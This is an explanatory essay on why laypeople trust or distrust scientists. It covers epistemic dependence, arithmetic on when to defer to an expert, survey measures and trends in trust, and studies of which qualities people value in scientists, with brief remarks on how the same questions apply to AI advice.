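# Why people trust or distrust scientists they cannot check, and what it predicts about trust in AI

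## What does it mean to trust an expert whose work you cannot check?

Public trust in science is non-scientists' willingness to rely on what scientists tell them. Philosophers, psychologists and survey researchers all study it, mainly because very little of what anyone knows about the world comes from personal observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the examples of birth, which many people have never watched, and the circulation of the blood, which most have never examined. They know about both because somebody told them.

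A parent whose pediatrician recommends the measles vaccine for her one-year-old cannot run a trial, and she probably could not tell a good trial from a bad one by reading it. But she can form an opinion of the pediatrician and of the scientists behind his advice. If she has her child vaccinated on his word, she trusts him, meaning she is willing to rely on what he says and risk harm to her child if he is mistaken or dishonest. Refusing would also mean relying on something she cannot check, either someone else's word about the vaccine or a guess.

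Trustworthiness consists of the qualities that make a source, here the doctor, deserve trust, such as competence and honesty. Perceived trustworthiness is what the parent believes about those qualities in him, and she may be wrong. Deference is narrower than trust. The parent defers if she adopts the doctor's conclusion because he holds it, without judging the evidence herself. She could also trust him enough to give his advice real weight but still read up and make her own decision.

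Trust should be calibrated, meaning that it should rise and fall with how reliable the source is. A parent who believes both her pediatrician and a seller of miracle cures is wrong to trust the seller. People can also trust too little. Rolin (2020), in *Trust in Science*, describes how prejudice leads hearers to discount speakers who deserve belief, while titles and positions can lend credibility to people who do not. We therefore can't judge whether high public trust in scientists is good or bad without knowing how reliable the scientists are.

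### Why dependence can be rational

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) argued that the parent would usually be less rational if she looked into the evidence for herself, even though doing so may seem more responsible. Epistemic dependence means having to rely on others for knowledge that one could not obtain or check oneself. Hardwig based his argument on a formula. Suppose the doctor has good reasons, meaning evidence, for believing some proposition *p*, and the parent has none. If she has good reasons to believe that he has good reasons to believe *p*, then she has good reasons to believe *p* as well.

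Her reasons are evidence that the doctor knows what he is talking about, but they add nothing to the case for *p*. The chain of trust has to end with someone who holds that evidence. But anyone who rejects the formula has to say that most beliefs in a complex society are irrational, and that they become more so as the society learns more, because each person can check a smaller share of what is known. Hardwig found that paradoxical. He also thought that people who insisted on thinking for themselves about everything would have cruder and less reliable beliefs than people who deferred.

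Scientists are in the same position as the parent, even about much of the work behind their own papers. Hardwig's main example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, one of whom, William Bugg, explained to him how the team had worked. The equipment took about 50 person-years to build and improve, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups then went through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 they were after. Many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result required it.

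In a 1991 paper that Rolin discusses, Hardwig held that a trustworthy witness must be honest, competent, conscientious and able to judge the limits of his own knowledge. He traced even competence partly to character, because learning a field and keeping up with it take self-discipline. In *Believing on Trust*, Kappel (2014) raised a fair objection to how Hardwig fitted trust into his formula. If a scientist already knows that her colleague has good reasons, she doesn't need to trust him. Trust matters in the more common case, where she believes him without sufficient evidence that he did his part properly. Kappel thinks she can still gain knowledge this way if she trusts selectively and stops when there are signs of trouble, which is close to calibrated trust.

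Hardwig allowed that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the answer, or is lying, covering for his peers or bowing to pressure from his field. Such charges matter less among fellow experts, who can test a biased colleague's argument on its merits. The parent cannot do that, so she must rely largely on the doctor's character. Hardwig also doubted that she could recognize an expert in the first place. He thought that by asking the right questions she might expose the more obvious quacks, but few others.

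### Choosing between experts

Suppose the parent now finds a second doctor, who advises against the vaccine. A general habit of believing what people say does not help her choose, because it supports both doctors equally. Hardwig thought that when experts disagree and the layperson cannot rank them, she should suspend belief or admit that her choice has no rational basis. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought that she can sometimes have grounds for believing that one doctor has better reasons than the other, even if she has no access to those reasons. He listed five kinds of evidence that she might use.

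A layperson can listen to two doctors argue. Much of what they say will be esoteric, Goldman's word for statements whose truth a person outside the field cannot assess, and she will be no better at judging whether the evidence supports the conclusion. But she may notice that one doctor answers every point while the other leaves objections unanswered, and take this as a sign that the first knows the subject better. This requires a real exchange of some length, and most people encounter expert opinion as a sentence or two in the news. The method can also mislead, because coached witnesses and practiced debaters sound well informed whether or not they are.

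A layperson can ask what other experts think, although their agreement adds weight only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Credentials are related evidence, because a degree or license records established experts' judgment that a candidate has mastered the field's methods and basic facts. To use credentials well, she has to know which institutions are strict and trust the people who run them. As Hardwig had noted, this extends her dependence on experts rather than ending it. Sometimes a whole profession's credentials are worth less than they seem. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued this about mental health practitioners.

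Evidence about interests is easier to find. If one doctor sells an alternative to the vaccine and the other has nothing to gain, and the parent has nothing else to go on, she should prefer the second. Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues examined published analyses of new cancer drugs. They found that 38% of the analyses with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap does not prove distortion, since companies may choose to fund analyses of their better drugs, but knowing the sponsor is still useful to a reader who knows nothing else. This kind of evidence does not help when both experts have a stake. A bias shared by an entire field is a more serious problem, because agreement and credentials then carry the same bias and an outsider has little chance of noticing.

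Goldman put most hope in track records. He argued that someone who knows no astronomy can still judge astronomers by their records, because a layperson may be unable to check a statement at one time but able to check it later. Hardly anyone in 2000 could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. If a person repeatedly gets such things right, especially when there were thousands of possible answers, luck is a poor explanation. Experts who have proved themselves this way can train others and vouch for them, which gives laypeople more reason to trust credentials than the credentials alone would.

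Laypeople often cannot check an expert's track record. Goldman concedes that a juror cannot research the past performance of two expert witnesses. A parent judging a vaccine has an even harder task, because she cannot see it work. A child who never catches measles might not have caught it without the vaccine either. The benefit shows up only in statistics, which other experts compile. Much of the science that people argue about in public, including long-range climate projections, is more like the vaccine than like an eclipse prediction, which anyone can check by watching the sky.

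### Trust and reliance

Asking whether it is reasonable to believe an expert is different from asking what kind of attitude trust is. Many philosophers answer the second question with Annette Baier's 1986 analysis, which Rolin summarizes. Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance. The parent relies on the clinic's refrigerator to keep the vaccine cold, and if it breaks down she will be disappointed, but the refrigerator has not wronged her. If the nurse knew about the breakdown and gave the injection anyway, the parent could rightly feel betrayed, because she had assumed that the nurse had some goodwill toward her and her child. On this account, that assumption turns reliance into trust.

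If science reliably caught frauds and ended their careers, laypeople could rely on scientists' incentives instead of their goodwill, because even a scientist who cared nothing for the public would report honestly out of self-interest. Hardwig doubted that any institution could protect itself that well against the people in it. Karen Frost-Arnold, in work that Rolin reviews, pointed out that incentives are enough only if someone always detects misconduct and effective punishment always follows, but peer reviewers do not audit every stage of a study. Torsten Wilholt's objection would hold even if every scientist were honest. Before scientists call a vaccine safe, they have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to err in either direction. A parent who trusts them therefore depends on their moral judgment as well as their accuracy.

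Rolin concludes that character and incentives supplement each other as grounds for trust, which seems right. Trust in the broad sense, a willingness to rely on someone's word, can rest on either. A person who tells a pollster that she has confidence in scientists might be thinking of their character or their incentives.

### Replacing one's own reasons, or weighing them

Even after the parent has decided whom to believe, she still has her own reasons, perhaps a cousin's child who ran a fever after the injection or an article she half remembers. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's judgment should replace such reasons. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the main argument for this view, which is based on track records. If the expert is right more often than you are, then whenever your own reasons lead you to reject the expert's answer, you will, on average,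 end up with a worse one.

Suppose a layperson answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and an expert 90%, independently of each other. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. Only the expert is right in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of cases, and only the layperson in 0.6 × 0.1 = 6%. So they disagree 42% of the time, and the expert is right in 36 out of 42 of those cases, or 86%. If the layperson always defers, she is right 90% of the time. If she overrides the expert in a random quarter of their disagreements, she loses a quarter of the 36% and gains a quarter of the 6%, so her accuracy falls to 90 − 9 + 1.5 = 82.5%.

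According to the rival total evidence view, a layperson should treat an expert's word as a weighty reason and add it to her own reasons. Its defenders argue that experts are fallible and may have missed something she knows. They also worry that people who have grown up trusting a corrupt authority will find it hard to see through that authority once they have set their own reasons aside.

This view fits the arithmetic better than it first appears to. Someone who weighed the two opinions correctly, using Bayes' rule and starting from even odds, would side with the expert in the example every time. She would be right 90% of the time, the same as someone who defers outright. Her own opinion would affect only her confidence, which would be 93% when the two of them agreed and 86% when they did not. The 7.5 points are lost by overriding at random. Overriding for a reason can improve accuracy if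 the reason picks out cases in which the expert is more likely wrong than right. The cousin's fever is not such a reason, but a parent may well have one if she knows that her child had a severe reaction to an earlier dose and that the doctor has not seen the record.

In Lange's version of the total evidence view, which he wrote with AI systems in mind, the user defers by default. She holds back if the question lies outside the authority's validated domain, if she has evidence of systematic bias or recurring error, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if she has reasons that the authority plausibly did not consider. In practice this is not far from replacement with some exceptions. The remaining dispute is largely about whether people would use the exceptions sparingly, and the example suggests that using them freely leads to much worse results.

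Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, asks why anyone should assume that an expert's judgment is evidence for what he judges to be the case. The example answers only by stipulating that the adviser is right 90% of the time. The parent doesn't know how reliable her adviser is, and has only Goldman's five kinds of evidence, with all their gaps, to go on. Suppose her way of choosing advisers finds a real expert with probability *q* and otherwise finds a confident quack who is right 30% of the time. If she defers, her probability of being right is 0.9*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), which beats her own 60% only when *q* is above one half. Much of the research on public trust in scientists is in effect about *q*, because it studies which signs people use to pick out experts and how good those signs are.

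The assumption of independence matters less. If the layperson tends to make the same mistakes as the expert, they disagree less often, and the expert is even more likely to be right when they do. A more serious limit is that the example concerns a question of fact, whereas the decision to vaccinate also depends on the parent's values and the risks she will accept.

AI raises the same question because people now take specialized advice from systems whose answers they cannot check. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) starts from Hardwig's point about dependence and asks what would justify trust in AI agents that gather and produce knowledge with little human input. Such a system might match the expert's 90%, but it is far less clear that it has a character to judge or goodwill to rely on.

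## How is trust in scientists measured, and how high is it?

Researchers usually measure trust in scientists with surveys. In most countries, most people say they trust scientists at least moderately. But the size of that majority depends on what researchers ask and which answers they count as trust, and some of the best-known figures are easy to misread.

### The questions

The longest-running measure is a question the General Social Survey has used with Americans since 1973. Interviewers name a list of institutions, including the scientific community, and ask whether people have a great deal of confidence, some or hardly any in those who run them.

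Pew Research Center, a polling organization in Washington, asks about scientists' motives instead. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 182*, a survey from October 2025, asked how much confidence people have in scientists "to act in the best interests of the public." The possible answers were a great deal, a fair amount, not too much or none at all. Someone who thinks scientists are brilliant but will work for whoever pays them should give Pew a low answer. Her answer to the General Social Survey is harder to predict, because confidence in the people who run science could refer to their ability or their motives.

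Both are single-item measures, which use one question to measure trust as a whole. Multidimensional scales use several questions to measure different qualities. In the Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory, which German psychologists published in 2015, people rate an expert on pairs of opposites such as competent–incompetent and honest–dishonest. The ratings give separate scores for expertise, integrity and benevolence.

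A 12-question scale from a study of 68 countries adds openness to these three. Respondents choose a point between two extremes, such as "very unqualified" and "very qualified."

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania uses 13 questions, which it groups into five factors. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASAPH W28 Compare Perceptions of Scientists Working on Vaccines to other Scientists* (2026) gives the wording:

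- Credibility covers whether scientists are competent, are trustworthy and "share my values."
- Prudence covers whether they "feel superior to others," cut corners to get grants, or create new problems while solving old ones.
- Unbiasedness covers whether they can "overcome human and political biases" and give the public unbiased conclusions.
- Self-correction covers how often peer review catches mistakes, and whether scientists own up to errors and act against fraud.
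- Benefit covers whether their findings have helped the country and "people like me."

These questions go well beyond the character of individual scientists. Someone could think scientists are honest and able but that peer review misses most errors, and only Annenberg's scale would detect that doubt. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2024) reports that the five factors predict support for more science funding.

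### The 68-country study

Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. The countries contain 79% of the world's population. A consortium of 241 researchers collected 88 samples, using one questionnaire in 37 languages. They set quotas for each sample of half men and half women, with a fifth in each of five age groups. They then weighted the answers to match each country's mix of age, gender and education.

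Respondents first read a short definition of scientists, which included people who study economics and history as well as medicine and physics. The team asked about scientists rather than science because "science" might suggest a method, an institution or a group of people. The team also included an instruction to choose "strongly disagree" to catch careless respondents, and dropped the roughly 24% of those who reached it but did not follow it.

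The average score was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means neither high nor low trust and 4 means somewhat high. No country had low trust on average. The standard deviation was 0.70, so if the scores followed a bell curve, roughly a fifth of people would score below 3, on the low-trust side.

The samples may make trust look somewhat higher than it is. The team collected the data online, except in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where interviewers met people in person. In several countries, including India, Kenya and Nigeria, people had to answer in English or French even though neither is the most widely spoken language. Cologna and colleagues say this probably brought in too many educated people, which weighting can only partly correct. People who distrust researchers are also presumably less willing to fill in their questionnaires.

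### Why the country rankings are risky

Measurement invariance means that a questionnaire works in the same way in every group that answers it. To see what can go wrong, suppose that a person's answer to one of the 12 questions is

answer = *a* + *b* × trust + chance error,

where *b* is how much the answer rises with each unit of trust, and *a* is where the answers start. Researchers test for invariance in steps:

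- Configural invariance requires only that the same questions belong together in every country, so that, for example, the questions about integrity form one group everywhere.
- Metric invariance also requires *b* to be the same in every country.
- Scalar invariance requires *a* to be the same as well. Two people with equal trust will then give the same answer on average, wherever they live.

The 68-country scale passed only the configural test. For the analyses, Cologna and colleagues cite a companion paper on the dataset, *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* (Mede, Cologna and colleagues, 2025).

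Comparing the countries' average scores is like comparing thermometer readings without knowing which scale each thermometer uses. Celsius and Kelvin have degrees of equal size but different zeros, so a rise of five degrees means the same on both, while a reading of 30 does not. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degrees of different sizes.

*Enhancing Trust in Science* (Chan, 2025), a review of recent threats to public trust, reports an American average of 3.86, which is 0.24 above the global average. But a gap of that size could appear with no difference in trust if the English word "qualified" sets a slightly lower standard than its translations, or if Americans are more willing to choose the end of a scale. Sampling error adds uncertainty in some countries. The smallest national sample had 312 people, and the largest standard error for a country was 0.133, which means a margin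 of about 0.26 either way.

Cologna and colleagues call this a common and to some extent unavoidable problem in multilingual surveys. It makes differences of a few ranks between countries unreliable, but it does not undermine comparisons between people in the same country who answered in the same language.

### Trends in the United States and Britain

Trends within one country avoid the translation problem if the question stays the same. Pew Research Center found that 87% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in April 2020, 73% in autumn 2023 and 77% in October 2025. Its *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* concludes that confidence remains lower than before the pandemic.

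That is true if "before the pandemic" means January 2019, when the figure was 86%. But when Pew first asked the question, in 2016, it was 76%, and only 21% had a great deal of confidence, compared with 28% in 2025. The comparison is imperfect because some people answered the 2016 survey by mail, but Pew's data fit a rise and then a fall better than a long decline. *The surprising truth about trust in science* (Pearson, 2026) quotes a 2025 executive order in which President Trump stated that confidence in scientists had "fallen significantly" over five years. He was right about the change since 2020, but confidence was no lower than in 2016.

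Pearson reports that in the General Social Survey, which has a longer record, more than 80% of Americans have had at least some confidence in the scientific community for 50 years. But the share with a great deal of confidence dropped sharply in 2022.

A survey published in April 2026 by the charity Wellcome and the research group More in Common found that 34% of people in Britain trusted science "a lot," down from 63% in 2020, though 84% had at least some trust. The share giving the top answer in Pew's surveys fell much less, from 39% in April 2020 to 28% in October 2025. Trust in Pew's data peaked in 2020, and if the same was true in Britain, part of the fall there was a return to normal.

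Pew found that Americans' confidence in all eight groups it asked about fell between April 2020 and autumn 2023. The share with at least a fair amount of confidence fell by 9 points for the military and the police, 13 for business leaders, 14 for scientists and 17 for school principals. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directs the Annenberg center, told Pearson that the decline in confidence in science looks very much like the declines elsewhere. Pew's figures are largely consistent with this, although confidence in scientists fell more than in most of the other groups.

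Scientists also started from a higher level of trust and remain near the top. In October 2025, 77% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists and 76% in the military, compared with 47% for journalists and 28% for elected officials. Scientists' own actions cannot fully explain the fall in trust, because people also lost confidence in school principals.

### How the cut-off makes the headline

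Pew's 77% combines the 28% of Americans who had a great deal of confidence in scientists with the 49% who had a fair amount. A journalist could accurately report either that 77% have confidence in scientists or that 28% have a great deal. IFLScience's *Americans divided over belief that US science is losing ground* mistakenly reported that 77% had a "great deal" of trust. Other researchers use a higher threshold than Pew. According to Rutgers' *Americans Largely Disapprove of Attacks on Science and Medicine, Survey Finds*, the share of Americans with "high trust" in scientists fell from 58% in 2020 to 36% in 2025.

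The answer choices also matter. Annenberg asks nearly the same question as Pew, about scientists acting in the interest of "people like you." In February 2026, only 13% answered "a great deal," compared with 28% in Pew's survey four months earlier. But Annenberg also offers "a lot," which 20% chose. Pew offers nothing between "a great deal" and "a fair amount," so people who would have said "a lot" must choose one of those instead. Annenberg's top two answers total 33%, which is much closer to Pew's figure.

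The most alarming recent figure comes from Chan, who writes that only 8% of American adults had great trust in science in June 2025, down from 32% two years earlier. The figure is from a panel survey on vaccination by the Annenberg center, and Chan refers readers to a supplement for the methodology. According to a table in the same article, 29% of respondents had a great deal of trust in "scientists in general" that same month, almost the same as Pew's 28% that October. The panel was therefore not unusually distrustful of scientists, and the 8% must come from a separate question about trust in science.

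| Survey | What people rated | Top answer | Wider count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan, June 2025 | Science | 8% | about 66% (all but little or no trust) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February 2026 | Scientists, to act in the interest of people like you | 13% | 70% (a moderate amount or more) |
| Pew Research Center, October 2025 | Scientists, to act in the public's interest | 28% | 77% (a great deal or a fair amount) |
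| Chan, June 2025 | Scientists in general | 29% | 75% (a great deal or some) |

The wider counts, which include more than the top answer, lie within 11 percentage points of each other, while the highest share of people choosing the top answer is more than three times the lowest. That share therefore seems to be a poor guide to the level of trust, although it can still show change over time if the question and answers stay the same.

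The large drop to 8% over two years is harder to explain. The share of people giving the top answer rose from 23% to 28% in Pew's surveys between 2023 and 2025, and barely changed in Annenberg's between February 2024 and February 2026, so there was no general collapse of trust in scientists. The fall that Chan reports was largest among Democrats, and it came soon after the Trump administration began cutting research agencies. This is a guess, but some people may have taken "science" to mean what the government was now doing with it, which would explain how they could trust scientists but not science.

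### One question or many

Pew's question has no neutral answer, so a person without an opinion has to choose a side or skip it. Annenberg offers a neutral answer on many of its questions, and many people choose it. In February 2026, 48% neither agreed nor disagreed that scientists share their values. Offering a neutral answer can change the headline figure a lot. According to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Confidence in science remains high but public questions adherence to science's norms*, 84% of respondents in February 2023 were at least somewhat confident that scientists provide trustworthy information in their own area. In the center's survey that month, only 67% agreed that scientists are trustworthy. Most of the rest, 23% of the whole sample, chose the neutral answer.

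The answer to a single question also doesn't show the reasons behind it. Suppose two parents are deciding whether to follow a vaccine recommendation. One rates scientists 3.5 on competence, integrity, benevolence and openness alike. The other gives them 5 for competence, 2 for integrity, 3 for benevolence and 4 for openness. Both average 3.5, and they might well give Pew the same answer. But the second parent thinks scientists are highly able and rather dishonest, so more proof of their ability would not reassure her.

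Researchers often average the dimensions of a multidimensional scale into one score, which again hides the difference between the two parents. Cologna and colleagues did this for their main results because people's answers to the 12 questions were closely related. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a set of questions, was 0.93 out of a possible 1. This may mean that many people base all their answers on one general impression of scientists.

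Longer scales also take up space in a questionnaire, and none has a record like the General Social Survey's. One question is probably good enough for tracking a long trend or for sorting people roughly into more and less trusting. It is much less useful for learning why people distrust scientists or what would change their minds.

### From answers to behavior

The 12-question scale measures how trustworthy people think scientists are, rather than trust itself. A parent could rate scientists as trustworthy and still be unwilling to risk her child's health on their advice.

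Cologna and colleagues therefore added three questions on "willingness to be vulnerable" to scientists' guidance, answered on a scale from "not at all" to "very strongly." They describe this as a behavioral measure of trust, because people who follow guidance give up some authority over their own decisions. People who were more willing also tended to rate scientists as more trustworthy. But the team still recorded only what people said they would do, and respondents did not have to act on their answers.

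Much of the evidence about vaccines also relies on what people say they would do. Lab Manager's *Less than half the US public believes that scientists can overcome human* describes Annenberg research that linked trust in science to willingness to take a Covid-19 vaccine. Stated willingness is closer to a real decision than a rating of scientists in general, but some people who say they are willing never get vaccinated.

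People who trust scientists in general may not accept particular findings. Pearson cites two surveys by the Edelman Trust Institute, a think tank in New York. In the first, which covered 28 countries in 2025, 76% of respondents trusted scientists. In the second, which covered 16 countries and was published in 2026, 70% believed at least one false or unproven health claim, such as that raw milk is healthier than pasteurized. The samples differed, but both percentages are so high that many people probably trust scientists and also believe things that most scientists reject. Some of them may not know what scientists think about these claims.

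Behavior is also an imperfect measure of trust. A parent who distrusts scientists may have her child vaccinated because the school requires it, and one who trusts them may miss the appointment because she could not get time off work. To infer trust from behavior, researchers would need to study choices people are free to make either way, and ask them why they chose as they did.

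## Which qualities do people look for in a scientist?

A parent may follow her pediatrician's advice because he seems competent, because he seems honest or because he seems to care about her child. Most research that separates these beliefs goes back to a model that the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman published in 1995. They wanted to explain trust at work, for example between an employee and a manager. They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions, even if one cannot monitor or control that person.

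### From ability to openness

In the model, this willingness depends largely on three beliefs about the other person:

- Ability is skill in the matter at hand. A good pediatrician may give poor advice about mortgages.
- Benevolence is goodwill toward the person who trusts him, apart from any wish to profit from her.
- Integrity means keeping to principles that she finds acceptable. A doctor who openly puts his income first is consistent, but the parent would not credit him with integrity.

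Whether a patient acts on her trust in a doctor also depends on how risky the action seems. She might take the doctor's word about a cough and still hesitate over surgery. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman expected integrity to matter most early in a relationship, because it takes time to learn whether someone cares about you. Most people never get to know the scientists they rely on, so on this view they never get past the early stage.

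Researchers adapted the model to scientists by treating benevolence as concern for society rather than for a particular person. Openness, the fourth dimension in the 68-country scale, came later. A scientist could be capable, honest and well-meaning but not open, if she kept her data to herself or ignored everyone outside her field.

### Competent but cold

In the 68-country survey, Cologna and colleagues found that people rated scientists highest on competence, averaging 4.02 out of 5, followed by integrity (3.58), benevolence (3.55) and openness (3.33). The order was the same on individual questions, where 78% thought scientists were qualified to do high-impact research, 57% that most were honest, 56% that most were concerned about people's well-being, and 42% that they paid attention to others' views.

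Few people think scientists are dishonest, though many seem unsure whether they are honest. The share who called scientists honest was 21 points lower than the share who called them qualified, mostly because more people chose the midpoint when rating honesty. Only 11% called scientists dishonest, compared with 5% who called them unqualified.

Fiske and Dupree (2014) give an earlier and gloomier account in *Gaining trust as well as respect in communicating to motivated audiences*. They asked people to rate many professions for warmth and competence, the two dimensions people use to judge social groups, according to Fiske's earlier work. Scientists scored high on competence and low on warmth. Fiske says in the Association for Psychological Science's *A Matter of Trust — and Narrative* that "people do believe we have the knowledge," but "our intentions are not necessarily trusted."

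Her conclusion depends on what warmth means. *Testing how different narrative perspectives achieve communication objectives and goals* describes it as a mixture of openness, honesty, sincerity and sociability. People may well think a mathematician is unsociable without suspecting her of lying.

Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens (2024), in *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists*, therefore measured warmth and morality separately. Each of their 2,780 American participants rated four scientific occupations, drawn at random from 45, for competence, assertiveness, morality and warmth. The morality questions used pairs such as "unfair–fair," and the warmth questions used pairs such as "uncaring–caring." Participants also said how much they trusted each occupation. All averages below are on scales from 1 to 7.

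| Occupation | Competence | Morality | Warmth | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoologist | 6.00 | 5.93 | 6.09 | 5.48 |
| Rocket scientist | 6.51 | 5.51 | 4.43 | 5.38 |
| Statistician | 6.04 | 5.38 | 4.10 | 5.01 |
| Psychologist | 5.76 | 5.56 | 5.48 | 4.89 |
| Meteorologist | 5.66 | 5.33 | 5.25 | 4.85 |
| Economist | 5.70 | 4.68 | 4.04 | 4.28 |
| Political scientist | 5.26 | 4.30 | 4.10 | 3.71 |

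People see rocket scientists as much colder than psychologists but trust them more. Statisticians and political scientists score the same for warmth, but people trust statisticians far more, presumably because they see statisticians as more competent and more moral. People see economists as about as competent as meteorologists but less moral, and trust them less. Coldness alone therefore seems to reduce trust in scientists very little. Fiske was right that intentions matter, but a low warmth score is weak evidence that people think scientists' intentions are bad.

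### Why the weights are hard to measure

Knowing how people rate scientists on each quality does not tell us how much each rating affects trust. The obvious approach is to see which rating goes most closely with trust. In the study by Gligorić and colleagues, trust had a correlation of 0.64 with morality, 0.53 with competence, 0.44 with assertiveness and 0.43 with warmth. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.)

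But people who think a scientist is moral usually think she is competent too. These two ratings had a correlation of 0.67, so part of the link between morality and trust might really be due to competence. Regression tries to separate them by estimating how much trust changes with one rating while the other stays the same. With two predictors measured in standard units, the formula for morality is

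weight of morality = (*r*₁ − *r*₁₂ × *r*₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂²),

where *r*₁ is the correlation of trust with morality, *r*₂ its correlation with competence, and *r*₁₂ the correlation between morality and competence. The published correlations give a weight of 0.52 for morality and 0.17 for competence. This leaves out warmth and assertiveness, but it shows how a modest difference between two correlations can turn into a threefold difference between two weights.

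The problem gets worse as the correlation between the qualities rises. Suppose the two qualities correlate at 0.9, and each correlates with trust at 0.60. Each then gets a weight of 0.32. If chance lowers one of the correlations with trust to 0.55, the weights become 0.55 and 0.05, and a researcher might conclude that only one quality matters. Gligorić and colleagues note that earlier studies of scientists found such high correlations between ability, integrity, benevolence and openness that researchers did not test their relative importance.

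The consistent answers in the 68-country survey may reflect one general impression of scientists. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* supports this idea with an experiment on the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden for president in 2020. Trump supporters in the group that learned of the endorsement understandably rated American scientists as more biased than other Trump supporters did (an effect of 0.16). But they also rated scientists as less well informed, by a similar amount (0.13). The endorsement was little evidence of how much scientists know, so doubts about scientists' motives had apparently spread to their competence.

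The answer also depends on what researchers are trying to predict. Gligorić and colleagues asked participants to imagine a complex national problem and divide 100 points of influence over the decision among seven parties. Scientists received 25.5 points on average, more than citizens (18.1), the participants themselves (16.6) or politicians (7.5). The points given to scientists correlated almost equally with their perceived morality (0.24) and competence (0.23). The formula gives morality a weight of 0.15 and competence a weight of 0.12. Morality is clearly more closely related than competence to whether people say they trust scientists, but only slightly more closely related to how much influence people would give them. Both correlations with influence are weak, and the task was hypothetical.

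### Separating the qualities by experiment

Researchers can avoid the problem of correlated ratings by inventing scientists and assigning their qualities at random. Seyd, Hamm and colleagues (2024), in *‘Follow the science’*, did this in February 2022 with about 1,500 people in Britain and 1,500 in the United States. Half of them read descriptions of four pairs of scientists who advised the government on Covid-19, and chose the one in each pair they would trust more to give reliable information about it. The other half chose between politicians.

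Each description had eight features, such as the quality of the scientist's work and how often she admitted that the evidence did not support earlier claims. Because the features varied independently, a competent scientist was no more likely than an incompetent one to be honest. The table shows how much more often people chose a scientist with the best version of each feature than one with the worst.

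| Feature | Scientists | Politicians |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality work | 27 points | 18 points |
| In touch with everyday life and people like yourself | 14 points | 17 points |
| Concerned with ordinary people's lives | 13 points | 16 points |
| Admits when evidence does not support past claims | 12 points | 10 points |
| Makes data and information public | 10 points | 11 points |

Competence had the largest effect for scientists. Independence came next. Scientists who considered only the evidence were chosen 61% of the time, compared with 40% for those who adjusted their decisions to politicians' beliefs. Whether scientists also took the needs of business into account made no difference.

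This is the best evidence here that competence matters most, but it has limits. Participants were asked who would give reliable information, which directs attention to competence. Few people hear a real scientist's work described as bluntly as "low quality". The experiment also used one feature for competence and several for motives and honesty. If the effects simply add up, a scientist who is in touch with people and concerned about them gains 27 points, as much as one whose work is of high quality.

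The same surveys asked about real scientists. Those who strongly agreed that scientists' predictions of infections had often been wrong trusted scientists almost 1.9 points less, on a scale from 0 to 10, than those who strongly disagreed. The gap was more than 3.3 points between people who thought scientists had never followed the coronavirus rules and people who thought they nearly always had. These figures may exaggerate the effect of behavior, because people who already distrusted scientists were probably quicker to believe they broke the rules.

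Other studies disagree about the order. Seyd (2025), in *What is trust (in science and scientists) and is it in crisis?*, cites some that put competence first and others that closely link trust to benevolence, truthfulness or openness. Surveys that ask people why they trust scientists also differ. Bromme, Mede and colleagues (2022), in *An anchor in troubled times*, found that 71% of Germans in November 2020 agreed that they trusted scientists because they are experts. Fewer agreed that they did so because scientists follow rules and standards (64%) or do research in the public interest (45%). In *Trust in science during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of internet users in South Africa, the most trusting 30% agreed most strongly with benevolence as a reason, and expertise was one of the two reasons they agreed with least.

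The experimental evidence suggests that competence matters most for people's stated trust in scientists as a source of information, and that independence from politicians matters almost as much. No study described here observed whether people followed a real scientist's advice, so we don't yet know which quality best predicts whether they act on it.

### Do they want what I want?

A scientist's competence may matter a great deal but be hard for a layperson to judge. Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich, who studied how people respond to risks, argued in the 1990s that people then ask an easier question, which is whether the expert wants what they want. A parent who cannot assess a doctor's knowledge of immunology may still notice whether he seems to care more about her child or about finishing on time. On this account, she will trust him if he appears to share the values she thinks matter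 in the situation.

Michael Siegrist, a Swiss researcher, applied this idea to gene technology. In work published in 2000, he found that people who trusted those who developed and used the technology saw more benefits and fewer risks in it, and were more willing to accept it. He and Cvetkovich also compared hazards and found that trust was closely correlated with perceived risk when people knew little about a hazard, but not when they knew a lot about it, as we would expect if people use trust as a substitute for knowledge. But the causation could also run the other way. Someone who dislikes gene technology on religious grounds may conclude that the people who develop it cannot be trusted.

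Cologna and colleagues also asked people which goals scientists should pursue and which they thought scientists did pursue. People gave the highest priority to improving public health (4.49 out of 5), followed by solving energy problems (4.38) and reducing poverty (4.09). They wanted all three to have more priority than they thought science gave them, and the gap was largest for poverty. Military technology came last, at 3.10, though country averages ranged from 1.88 in Uruguay to 4.07 in the Democratic Republic of Congo. People tended to think it received too much attention.

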